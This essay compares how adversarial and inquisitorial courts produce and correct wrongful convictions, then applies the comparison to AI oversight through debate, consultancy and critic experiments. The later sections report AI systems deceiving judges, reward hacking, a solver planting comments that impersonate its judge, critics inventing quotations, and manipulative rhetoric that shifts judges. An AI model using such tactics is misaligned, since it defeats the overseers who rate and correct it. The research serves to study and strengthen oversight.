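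The definitions differ, which affects the comparison between traditions. According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data*, an American exoneree must have escaped all the consequences of the conviction. An authorised official must also have declared the person innocent, or the person must have received a full pardon, an acquittal or a dismissal of the charges after new evidence of innocence emerged. That evidence need not be the official reason for the decision, so the registry may include some guilty people. NYU Law's *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a complaint that one district attorney's office was giving the "false impression" that all its successful cases were exonerations.

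EUREX requires a final conviction, meaning that the ordinary appeals are over or the time for them has passed. It leaves out Amanda Knox, an American who spent almost four years in an Italian prison before an appeal court acquitted her. It would also leave out everyone acquitted in France's Outreau affair, Europe's best-known example of narrative error, because none of their convictions became final.

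This rule matters most in countries where an appeal is a second trial. If a Dutch appeal court acquits an innocent person, the wrongful conviction never enters the registry. American appeal courts look mainly for legal mistakes, so a similar conviction there may stand for years and later be added to the registry. The Dutch defendant is better off, but both trial courts made the same mistake.

Figures on reopened cases are also hard to interpret. French reviews have cleared fewer than twenty people of a *crime* since 1945, which might be because the courts are accurate or because review is hard to obtain. A reopened case can also end in another conviction. The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case of six people convicted of a killing in Breda, but the court that reheard it found them guilty again.

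### Guilty pleas and penal orders

Most convictions do not come from the kind of trial that defenders of the two traditions argue about. About 70% to 80% of defendants in England and Wales plead guilty, a smaller share than in the United States. In continental Europe, many people receive a penal order, which becomes final unless they object. Swiss prosecutors issue these orders themselves. Gwladys Gilliéron found that most successful requests to reopen Swiss convictions concerned penal orders.

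We can learn little about judge-led trials from wrongful convictions in which no judge questioned a witness. These include the convictions of well over a hundred people in Harris County, Texas, who pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory had tested what the police took from them. The tests later showed that the substances were not illegal drugs. These cases aren't evidence against cross-examination either, because no witness was cross-examined.

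False guilty pleas are probably also harder to find than false verdicts. In Harris County the laboratory eventually tested the evidence, but few people who plead guilty have untested evidence that could clear them. In England, appealing after a guilty plea is extremely difficult. A person who accepts a modest fine by post may decide that contesting it would cost more than paying.

A comparison of trials should therefore leave these cases out, but a comparison of whole systems must include them, because a country with excellent trials may still convict many innocent people if it persuades most defendants to avoid a trial. Lupária and Greco recommend the Italian approach, which allows plea bargains only for less serious offences and requires a judge to examine each bargain. This might help the bakery's owner, whose lawyer would no longer have to weigh a tempting offer against the risk of a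 long sentence.

### Arguments that one tradition is safer

The Swiss criminologist Martin Killias holds that every system convicts innocent people, but some do so more often than others. He says Swiss police work hard to rule out other suspects, which could be one reason a system convicts fewer innocent people. The Swiss reopening data fit this view, since they contain relatively few errors from full trials. But they fit equally well with the possibility that errors in full trials are harder to discover, or that those cases are harder to reopen.

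Grunewald argues that German procedure is better equipped to filter out the innocent because the duty to find the truth continues through the investigation, the trial and the stages after it. Most German convictions can be appealed to a court that hears new evidence, while American appeal courts normally accept the jury's findings of fact.

His main example nevertheless counts strongly against German courts. The farmer Rudolf Rupp's wife, his two daughters and the older daughter's fiancé all confessed in detail to a part in his death. None of them had an IQ above 70. Police searched the farm and found no trace of blood, and all four took back their confessions once they had lawyers. The court convicted them anyway. Even after Rupp's body was found intact, the judges who acquitted them believed that at least one of them had been involved in his death.

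Grunewald doesn't think this case refutes his argument, since the police may have caused the error through their own tunnel vision. This defence is too generous, because the legal duty to examine both sides is supposed to protect against tunnel vision. He concedes that the question must stay open until researchers know more about Germany's wrongful convictions. The available estimates don't help answer it. Rolf Eschelbach, a judge at the Federal Court of Justice, thought that more than a quarter of convictions for serious crimes were probably wrong, but he had no statistics, and a former president of the same court criticised his method.

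The Canadian legal scholar Kent Roach has studied both traditions for longer than most. Grunewald cites his 2010 article *Wrongful Convictions* for the view that many causes of these errors lie in human behaviour and that inquisitorial systems may be especially prone to tunnel vision. In *Justice for Some* (2025), Roach argues that immediate causes such as false confessions, mistaken witnesses and bad forensic evidence are much the same everywhere, while remedies vary widely.

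Remedies for wrongful convictions vary even between places that share a trial tradition. England and Georgia both hold adversarial trials, but the same mistake would have very different chances of correction in each. Troy Davis, convicted of killing a police officer in Georgia, had to prove his innocence by clear and convincing evidence. Almost all the witnesses against him had taken back their testimony, but the courts found this insufficient, and Georgia executed him. Roach thinks English judges would very likely have found the conviction unsafe. England also has a public commission that can investigate old convictions and send them back to the courts, and it has referred more than 850 cases since 1997, out of more than 32,000 applications.

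Roach's claim about causes is hard to test. False confessions appear in about a third of the early EUREX cases, against 15% of American exonerations in 2024. The difference might come from how continental police interrogate suspects, or only from the fact that EUREX consists mainly of homicides, where police press hardest for a confession. Grunewald reports that false accusations by supposed victims play a part in known German cases, but that mistaken eyewitnesses play little part. De Beuf and Otgaar add that a factor common in wrongful convictions need not have caused them, because it may be just as common when courts convict the guilty.

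The European data also lack the factor most relevant to this debate, inadequate defence, which the American registry found in 33% of the 2024 cases. Schneider and colleagues do not record it because a lawyer's failure to investigate rarely appears in public sources. EUREX therefore cannot show whether a weak defence lawyer does less harm when an official has a duty to look for exculpatory evidence.

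Italy's reformed trials are largely adversarial, but prosecutors must still look for evidence on both sides. Lupária and Greco write that this mixture of the two traditions should have produced few wrongful convictions, but they find that the figures do not support this. Besides the 153 compensated wrongful convictions, Italy paid for about 27,500 cases of unjust detention between 1991 and 2018.

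These figures do not show that the mixture failed. Some of the compensated convictions may date from before the reform, and nobody has a comparable count for the old procedure. Most people counted as unjustly detained were later acquitted or had cases that went no further, so in many of these cases a later stage of the procedure worked. Italian judges also never fully accepted their passive role. They have often used a power to order evidence themselves, which the reformers had meant for exceptional circumstances. Italy does show that a sensible combination of rules does not guarantee success, and that legislators can't assume judges will follow the design.

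### Dutch courts and the case file

The Netherlands comes closer than France to deciding cases from a written file. A prosecutor leads the investigation and assembles the file. Professional judges decide the case without a jury, and they seldom question witnesses or experts at the hearing because the file already holds their statements. *Truth-finding, procedural traditions and cultural trust* (Brants and Field, 2016) describes two cases in which this went wrong.

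In 2000 an attacker sexually assaulted two children in a park in Schiedam, near Rotterdam, and killed one of them. Police suspected a passer-by they knew to be a paedophile. He confessed during long interrogations but soon retracted it. He did not match the surviving boy's description of the attacker, his DNA was not at the scene, and his alibi left him almost no time to commit the crime. Two courts convicted him anyway. They found the boy not credible and accepted the prosecution's unlikely explanations for the timing and for the unknown DNA on the body.

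The case collapsed only because another man confessed unprompted and his DNA matched. The prosecution service then set up an inquiry under Frits Posthumus, a senior prosecutor, which found that the police had pressured the suspect and ignored evidence in his favour. They had also pressed the injured boy, with the help of a child psychologist, to admit that he had invented his description. Scientists at the state forensic laboratory had twice told prosecutors that they seriously doubted the suspect's guilt, because the only DNA on the body and the weapon belonged to someone unknown. The scientists left these doubts out of their written report, and the prosecutors did not disclose them to the court or the defence.

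A judge who depends on the file can't ask about a doubt that isn't in it. That was part of the problem here, but the file did contain the boy's description, the alibi and the unidentified DNA. The judges read this evidence for innocence and explained it away one item at a time. A more complete file would have made that harder, but probably not impossible.

Lucia de Berk's case is more disturbing in one respect, because Brants and Field think nobody broke the rules. A court sentenced de Berk, a nurse, to life in prison for murdering patients. She never confessed, and there was no direct evidence. The first court had relied on statistics about deaths during her shifts, but the appeal court set those statistics aside. On appeal, an expert requested by the defence testified that he now believed someone had deliberately killed one of the child patients. The judges found support in de Berk's diary,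 where she wrote of a "compulsion", which she explained as laying tarot cards for dying patients.

The appeal court then used the first death to explain the others. If de Berk had murdered one child, and other deaths also seemed inexplicable, she had presumably caused those as well. This made the case look much stronger than it was, because the deaths seemed to confirm one another when the argument about the rest depended on the first child having been murdered. That argument failed after an academic, Ton Derksen, found an expert on this kind of natural death in children. The Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008, and another court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

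### Stories without anchors

Three Dutch legal psychologists, Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag, had warned about such reasoning long before either case. In *Anchored Narratives* (1993), they agreed with Pennington and Hastie that courts judge evidence by fitting it into a story, but argued that a good story proves nothing until the evidence connects it to general rules the court can safely believe. They called these connections anchors.

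In the bakery case, the neighbour's statement supports the prosecution's story only if people who say they saw a familiar van usually did see it. That rule often holds, but it can fail, for example when a police officer has told the witness the answer. The court therefore needs a smaller story about how the police interviewed the neighbour, and this story needs its own anchor, perhaps a recording. The court continues in this way until it reaches rules it has no reason to doubt in this case.

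The three researchers examined 35 Dutch cases they considered doubtful. They argued that judges had accepted well-formed stories even though crucial parts had poor anchors or none. They proposed rules requiring a court to say which story it accepts and what anchors each essential part. Separate parts would need separate anchors, and the court could not convict if a competing story was anchored equally well. These rules would have exposed the weakness in the case against de Berk, because a single expert's opinion supported several charges.

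The researchers also suggested that Dutch courts might have made scores of unnoticed mistakes. At the time, the country had officially acknowledged two miscarriages of justice, one in 1923 and one in 1984. Almost the whole legal profession dismissed the research as unscientific. Their objection to the number was reasonable, because a collection of doubtful cases can't show how often courts go wrong, and the researchers had no independent proof of who was innocent. Later cases such as Schiedam confirmed that courts did make the kind of error the researchers described, but not that such errors were common.

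The theory also has a practical limit, because every general rule about human behaviour has exceptions and a court that kept demanding further anchors could never convict anyone. Judges must decide where to stop, using the same common sense that made the story seem plausible. Writing the anchors down is still useful, because an appeal court can then see which assumption each part of the verdict depends on.

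### How trust in officials delays correction

Brants and Field attribute the slow Dutch response to what they call cultural trust, the assumptions a legal system relies on and seldom checks. The Dutch trust the integrity of police, prosecutors and judges. Under Dutch case law, courts must assume that the file contains everything relevant unless an omission is glaringly obvious or the defence can show what is missing. The defence usually can't, because it does not investigate the case itself.

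Trust on this scale also affects the count of known errors. If lawyers believe that their courts do not convict innocent people, few of them will look for such cases, and the lack of known cases will seem to confirm their belief. Some officials did know about the error in the Schiedam case, because forensic scientists had used it in a course for about 200 police officers and prosecutors as an example of how DNA evidence had led to a wrongful conviction. One person who attended told outsiders and lost his job.

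England has a different weakness, which is that its courts rely on the defence to find whatever the police have missed. In 198 weeks of observing English defence lawyers around 1990, Mike McConville and colleagues saw only eighteen interviews with possible defence witnesses. The lawyers mostly waited for the prosecution's papers and asked their clients to comment on them. This evidence is old, but similar failures occurred in later cases. When Sam Hallam was tried for murder, for example, his lawyers did not examine the photographs on his own mobile phone.

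The police can't be relied on to find evidence that helps the defence. Ivan Fergus named four alibi witnesses in his first interview, and prosecutors asked the police seven times to follow them up. In the six months before the trial, the police traced none of them. Fergus had been falsely identified, and the police apparently saw no reason to help the defence. Official guidance calls for such inquiries, but the defence has no effective way to enforce it.

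The Court of Appeal usually requires fresh evidence, on the assumption that a competent defence presented everything else at trial. A defendant whose lawyer did nothing may therefore be disadvantaged both at trial and on appeal. In 2015 the government rejected a parliamentary committee's proposal to consider letting the court quash a conviction because of serious doubt alone. Judges defended the existing rule on the ground that the jury had the advantage of seeing the witnesses, although psychological research suggests that watching a witness's body language helps very little.

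The Dutch have changed more, but mostly by strengthening their officials. Forensic scientists' doubts must now go into the case file. Since 2012, new expert insight into known facts can justify reopening a case, and a convicted person can ask the procurator-general at the Supreme Court for further investigation. An advisory commission with outside members may help the procurator-general, but he decides what it examines. Ministers rejected an independent commission like England's as unsuitable for an inquisitorial system. Defence lawyers gained a general right to attend police interrogations only in 2016, after years of pressure from European law.

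Brants and Field infer the effect of trust from selected cases and from how institutions reacted. They do not measure whether more trusting countries take longer to correct mistakes, and financial incentives explain some of the same behaviour. English legal aid, for instance, paid solicitors by the number of pages disclosed, regardless of how long they spent reading them. Their argument can still help someone designing a procedure decide where to put the outside check. In the Netherlands, someone other than the prosecutor should be able to test whether the file is complete. In England, someone should check whether the defence investigated at all before an appeal court assumes that it did.

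### What a fair comparison would need to measure

A fair comparison would start with every innocent person convicted at a first trial and record when, if ever, each error was discovered. A system would then get credit for correcting errors quickly on appeal, but the original errors would still be counted. Researchers would also need to compare similar crimes and separate contested trials from guilty pleas and penal orders.

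Finding errors without waiting for someone to complain is harder. Virginia came close to doing this by accident. A laboratory scientist had kept biological samples in case files from the 1970s and 1980s, and the state later had them tested whether or not the prisoner had asked. Toglia and colleagues report that a few well-designed studies of cases with DNA evidence estimated the share of wrongful convictions at about 11%, while most estimates for capital cases are between 1% and 5%. The estimates vary widely because the methods and the crimes differ.

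Two countries could compare their rates of wrongful conviction by DNA testing random samples of stored evidence in the same way. If one wrongly convicted 2% of defendants and the other 4%, researchers would need conclusive results from about 1,100 cases in each country to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Few countries have kept evidence systematically enough to do this. DNA testing would also miss many of the false stories that matter most here, because a crime that never happened leaves no evidence to test. In 2024, 35% of American exonerations were in cases where no crime had occurred.

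For those cases, independent investigators could re-examine random samples of closed files without knowing the verdicts. The samples would have to include acquittals, since a country can protect innocent defendants simply by convicting fewer people. The investigators' judgments would be less certain than a DNA match. They could repeat the original investigators' mistakes if they used only the file, so they would need to interview witnesses again and look for evidence that nobody had collected.

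Researchers should also study false accusations that did not end in conviction. Jon Gould and colleagues examined 460 cases in the United States, comparing wrongful convictions with cases in which the authorities cleared an innocent defendant in time. The same comparison across several countries could show whether an investigating judge, a defence lawyer or an appeal court stopped the false story, and how long the accused had been detained by then.

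## Choosing between debate and a single questioned adviser for AI oversight

People who train and use AI systems face a problem much like a court's, because they have to judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. A long computer program may fail in one rare case, or a summary of 500 documents may leave out the one that matters. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. The supervisor can be a person, or a weaker AI model that people have more reason to trust.

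A bad judgment can do more harm than letting one wrong answer through, because developers train many AI systems on ratings from people or other models. Training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common, so if the raters can't tell a true answer from a merely convincing one, the system learns to be convincing. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system learns to exploit the rater's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

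### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Suppose an insurer gives a strong AI system every record about the bakery fire and asks whether the baker started it. The claims officer has no time to read the records, so she depends on what the system shows her.

In a debate, the insurer runs two copies of the system, one assigned to argue that the baker started the fire and the other that old wiring did. They write their opening arguments at the same time, then read and answer each other's, and the claims officer decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018. It depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. If they are, a system trained to win debates would do best by telling the truth.

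Consultancy uses only one copy. A coin toss decides which answer it must defend, so half the time it argues for something false. The claims officer may be allowed to question it.

In open consultancy, the single AI adviser chooses which answer to defend. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, also wanted developers to train the adviser to be as convincing as possible. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that they and others have used the term for advisers without that training, which are easier to resist.

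*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) was the first careful comparison of debate with consultancy. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge first gave a probability for each of two answers. Each debater then wrote up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge could comment or ask questions, gave new probabilities, and either stopped or took a small penalty to continue. A consultant had twice the space per round, so the judge saw as much text either way.

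The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who says 50% without extra rounds scores −1. One who reaches 90% on the right answer after three extra rounds scores about −0.3, but one who ends 90% sure of the wrong answer scores below −3. The formula therefore rewards judges for admitting doubt, unlike a verdict of guilty or not guilty.

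### An assigned advocate is not an investigating judge

Debate resembles an adversarial trial, but consultancy does not closely resemble an official inquiry, so these experiments are not a good comparison of adversarial and inquisitorial procedure.

| | Who chooses the account to defend | Who looks for its weaknesses | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The experimenter, who assigns one to each side | The opponent and the judge | Both debaters |
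| Consultancy | A coin toss | The judge alone | The consultant |
| Open consultancy | The adviser | The judge alone | The adviser |
| Inquisitorial procedure | The investigating official, after looking for evidence both ways | The same official, the trial court and the defence | The official and the court, which can order more |

Consultancy is like a trial in which only one side, chosen at random, has a lawyer. No continental court works this way. An investigating official is meant to be neutral and has no assigned answer, and a trial judge who doubts a witness can call another or send for a document. The claims officer can only question the consultant, who may be hiding the document. Thomas Quick's case is the closest to consultancy of those in earlier sections, because nobody in court disputed the confession.

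Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training by human ratings, in which the system actively tries to mislead the rater, and not as a model of any court. When debate beats consultancy, we learn that an opponent helps if the only informant may be lying, but not whether lawyers find the truth better than investigating judges do.

Open consultancy comes closer to an official inquiry, because the adviser chooses which answer to defend and will usually choose the one it believes is true. But it still argues for that answer and need not mention the evidence against it, like an investigator who files only the incriminating statements. A fair counterpart to an official inquiry would reward the system for accuracy, require it to report evidence on both sides, and let the judge search the records herself. Some of the experiments below include parts of this, but none includes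 all of it.

### The first experiments

Michael's group recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debating team. In human debates, judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in human consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, while consultancies averaged 4.

Dishonest consultants were a large part of the problem, deceiving judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence the consultant was hiding. A judge with the power to demand the record would have had a better chance of finding it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in a quarter the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening claims.

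The gap disappeared when GPT-4, a leading model at the time, did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 debated poorly, repeating its quotations and seldom addressing what its opponent had written. Judges did better when it had to defend the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because it lied so clumsily that they could tell which answer it had been assigned. These results should be read with some caution, since the researchers added consultancy only about four months into the project, and the ten-point gap between the human groups was just large enough to be statistically significant.

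More capable models are better at lying. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Debate helped the judges in these tests, where the debaters again had a text that the judges could not see.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks in 2024, with weak AI models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the effects as weak or absent when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The 2024 study also let the system choose which answer to defend, with or without an opponent, and neither arrangement was consistently better. The opponent helped when the system had chosen a wrong answer but did harm when it had chosen the right one, much as a skilful defence lawyer lowers confidence in a story whether or not it is true.

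### Hearing two sides and hearing them reply

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, can compare the two, and can read each side's reply to the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested these differences separately in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model to argue about the same kind of story, and a version of GPT-4 judged 433 questions.

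| Set-up | What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A separate session for each answer, with the two ratings averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, by advocates who have not read each other's | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with replies | 77% |

Debate has a nine-point advantage over single consultancy. Four points come from hearing a case for each answer, and another three from seeing the two cases side by side. That leaves two points for rebuttal, and some of that may be because debaters and consultants were trained differently. When Arnesen and colleagues ran single-round debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, the judge did just as well.

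This result is surprising to anyone who thinks confrontation is central to an adversarial trial, but the small models may have been bad at refuting each other. Rebuttal also differs from cross-examination, because a debater only comments on a fixed text, while cross-examination can bring out facts from a witness that no one has yet mentioned. The result therefore supports hearing a second side but is only weak evidence about questioning witnesses. The 1972 experiment on fifty facts about a tavern fight had the same limit.

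Training against an opponent also changed what the models learned. Judges became about four points more accurate as the debaters improved, but no more accurate as the consultants did. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters who won with one judge also tended to win with another. This was much less true of consultants, who had probably learned the weaknesses of the judge that trained them.

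In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported a test closer to how a developer might use a second model. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with answers that software can check. A strong model wrote a solution and defended it to a weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model read the solution, decided whether it agreed, and explained why.

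The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly. The judges that the critic helped mostly stopped approving wrong solutions and did not reject many more right ones. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not help as much as the critic did.

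The pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. One judge largely stopped checking when it had a critic. It verified the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct rulings without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the criticism as if it were testimony, much as a court may do with an expert's report. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

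Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds changed few verdicts. Unlike a defence lawyer, the critic was also free to agree, so it was more like a second expert whom a court asks to check the first. Either legal tradition can arrange such a check. The study is therefore better evidence for independent review than for a contest between assigned sides.

### Judges who already lean towards an answer

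The judges in the story experiments began with almost no opinion, which is an unusually favourable starting point. A claims officer will often already know what the system concluded and that it is usually right.

Recchia and colleagues tested people in this position. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four questions on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban. They could question an AI adviser and knew that it was right most of the time. The adviser was right on three of each person's four questions, or 75%. After talking to it, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

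Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on questions where the adviser was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. It fits the 2024 finding on opponents, except that the arguments did no harm on questions where the adviser was right.

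The second study resembled an inquiry more closely, because the judges could search for themselves. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about twenty minutes of online research per question. The participants saw the AI system's answer before they began, and their research made them more confident in it even when it was wrong. This happened even to those who stood to earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Damaška saw the same danger in judges who read the file first.

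Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same AI system. The list did not help, and experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Another ten people worked without any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of these ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than almost all of them. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the result is a reason to let judges investigate before they see the adviser's conclusion.

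In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 participants to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate or a consultancy by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

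Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Comparing these changes overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group happened to start lower and had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but not much better than guessing between two statements. Debate did correct more people than it misled, which matters in a test where half of them began with the wrong idea.

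The results for AI judges were uneven. When the researchers gave them no artificial beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, and Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude's decline could be chance, but Gemma's is too large for that. The results may have differed because debate works best when the judge is weak enough to need help and strong enough to follow the arguments. Carro and colleagues consider this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly.

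The researchers also tested juries. Combining the votes of several people who had read a debate gave 62.5% accuracy, and 65.3% when confident votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the case after reading the debate did not improve accuracy. In panels of identical AI models, discussion mostly made the minority adopt the majority's view. Minority judges switched more often when they were right than when they were wrong, and seven judges did no better than three. Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models, from 58% to 64%. Those models also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

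### Rhetoric in front of a judge

An opponent can answer a false claim more easily than a misleading style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent, and had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, add logical fallacies or repeat the first information the judge had seen. In some cases they rewrote the arguments against the culprit, and in others those against the innocent suspect.

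Judgments by 369 people shifted towards whichever side used these techniques by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. The study was too small to show which technique mattered. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already moved at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. The effect might be larger if someone tailored the arguments to individual judges or trained a system to find better techniques, which they did not do.

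Only 30% of the participants could say afterwards which side had used manipulative rhetoric. Of those who could, 48% had agreed with that side, compared with 63% of the others. Participants whose written explanations relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, although people who think of it unprompted may simply be better at solving detective stories.

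The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This seems to contradict the experiments on mock trials in which the last speaker had the advantage. But the researchers used only four stories and kept the same speaking order in every version of a story. The true accusation came first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could have arisen only because the mysteries in the first pair were easier. Anyone running debates can avoid this problem by showing each order to half of the judges.

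The average of the two figures is also little better than guessing. The judges often accused the wrong person, even though both sides had spoken and no one had invented any facts. The study did not include consultancy for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a single adviser would have misled the judges more.

### When the opponent learns to win

A developer can change an AI system's incentives during training and observe the effect, whereas lawyers' incentives change slowly, through pay, promotion and professional culture. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with hard mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. The researchers knew the answers but kept them out of the training, except in one comparison run.

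Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. The peak without a critic was 72.6%, and a solver trained on the known answers reached 77.3%. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the stability is valuable because a developer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when to stop training.

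The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Some critics were also instructed to act as an "honest broker" by confirming correct solutions and criticising only serious flaws. By the end of training, however, they conceded as rarely as critics instructed to attack. Prosecutors who have a duty to seek justice can similarly come to neglect it when they earn bonuses for convictions.

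The critics also learned to fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, they wrote at great length and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words made the contest more even but left too little room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. A right of reply helped in that case, though it did not in the tests by Arnesen's and Elasky's groups. Rebuttal may therefore matter most when the judge is too weak to notice that an accusation is false.

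Kenton and colleagues also tried something like a neutral official. They used known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whatever it was. The critic improved only slowly. In a separate test it learned to recognise wrong solutions well, so its main difficulty was convincing the judge. A neutral adviser can evidently fail even when it can recognise the right answer and is rewarded only for persuading the judge of it. This kind of reward also requires somebody to know the truth already.

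### A judge who chooses what to check

An investigating judge's greatest advantage over the claims officer is the power to decide where to look. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out mathematically when a person could use such a power to rely on a single AI system. The system makes one fixed claim, for example that a conference schedule has no clashes. The person picks a requirement at random and checks it against the records. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it only after enough checks have passed. Since the system can't predict what she will pick, defending the schedule eloquently doesn't help the claim pass.

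If a fifth of the requirements in a large schedule are broken, fourteen random checks will expose at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only one in twenty is broken, reaching the same confidence takes about sixty checks. More checks also make it more likely that a true claim is rejected, because people make mistakes. If the person checking wrongly fails 1% of sound entries, a perfect schedule has about a 13% chance of being rejected over fourteen checks and about a 45% chance over sixty.

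This method suits claims that divide into many parts, each of which somebody can check. The story of the bakery fire doesn't divide this way, because no one can list all the facts that would have to be true if the baker were guilty. The list would leave out the bank's letter if nobody had thought of it. Zhang and colleagues also have no results from people yet. In their simulations, an AI model took the person's place, and whether the accepted answers were more accurate depended on the task and the models.

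### What the courts can teach, and where the comparison fails

The advice about what a judge should read first probably applies to AI oversight too. People who saw an AI system's answer before doing their own research behaved much like judges who had read the case file. Before seeing the system's conclusion, an overseer can write down a provisional view, or at least what evidence would settle the question. This takes a few minutes and requires no legal training.

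Debate, like an adversarial trial, needs a capable opponent. New York's appointed defence lawyers often investigated nothing, and a critic that is no better than the judge adds as little as they did. In both settings, the opponent also needs access to the evidence. Some of debate's best results come from tests in which both debaters could read the whole story. If only one could, the other would have to guess what to challenge.

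Lawyers on opposite sides have different memories, training and contacts, but two copies of one model have the same training, so if one has a fact wrong, the other usually will too. Telling them to disagree changes what they argue for but doesn't give them knowledge they both lack. None of these experiments measured how often two opposing debaters miss the same error, although the panels of identical judges show how badly agreement between copies can mislead. Using models from different developers should help, though probably less than it seems, because they learn from much of the same text.

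An overseer can start again with a fresh copy of an AI system, but not with a human witness. The bakery's neighbour can't unhear the officer's mention of the baker's van. A fresh copy hasn't seen the earlier questions, so the overseer can ask it the same thing in neutral words and compare the answers. If the answers change with the wording, that is a useful warning, though consistent answers don't show that the system is right.

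AI developers can also run the same thousand questions with known answers through debate and open consultancy and count the mistakes. Courts can't do this, and the legal comparison in the previous section failed because nobody knows how many innocent people each country convicts. But oversight is meant for questions without known answers, where developers can't count the mistakes either, and success on mathematics or short stories may not predict success on those questions.

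Finally, someone overseeing an AI system that reviews medical research may, unlike a criminal court, lose as much by rejecting a true finding as by accepting a false one. A critic that makes the judge more sceptical of everything would therefore suit the court better than the overseer.

### An investigator followed by an opponent

Besides relying on one adviser or two rivals, an overseer can have one system investigate neutrally and then let an opponent attack whatever that system approves.

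Suppose 1,000 claims need checking and 200 are false. The investigator catches 70% of the false claims, which leaves 60. It also wrongly rejects 5% of the 800 true claims, which leaves 760. An independent opponent then attacks every claim the investigator approved. It catches 72% of the remaining false claims and defeats 6% of the remaining true ones.

| | False claims accepted | True claims lost | Share of accepted claims that are false |
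|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 60 | 40 | 7.3% |
| With an independent opponent | 17 | 86 | 2.3% |
| With an opponent that shares the investigator's blind spots | 60 | 86 | 7.7% |

The independent opponent removes about 43 false claims but also about 46 true ones. This is an excellent trade if each false claim is an accusation that would send an innocent person to prison, but it may not be if the claims are useful scientific results.

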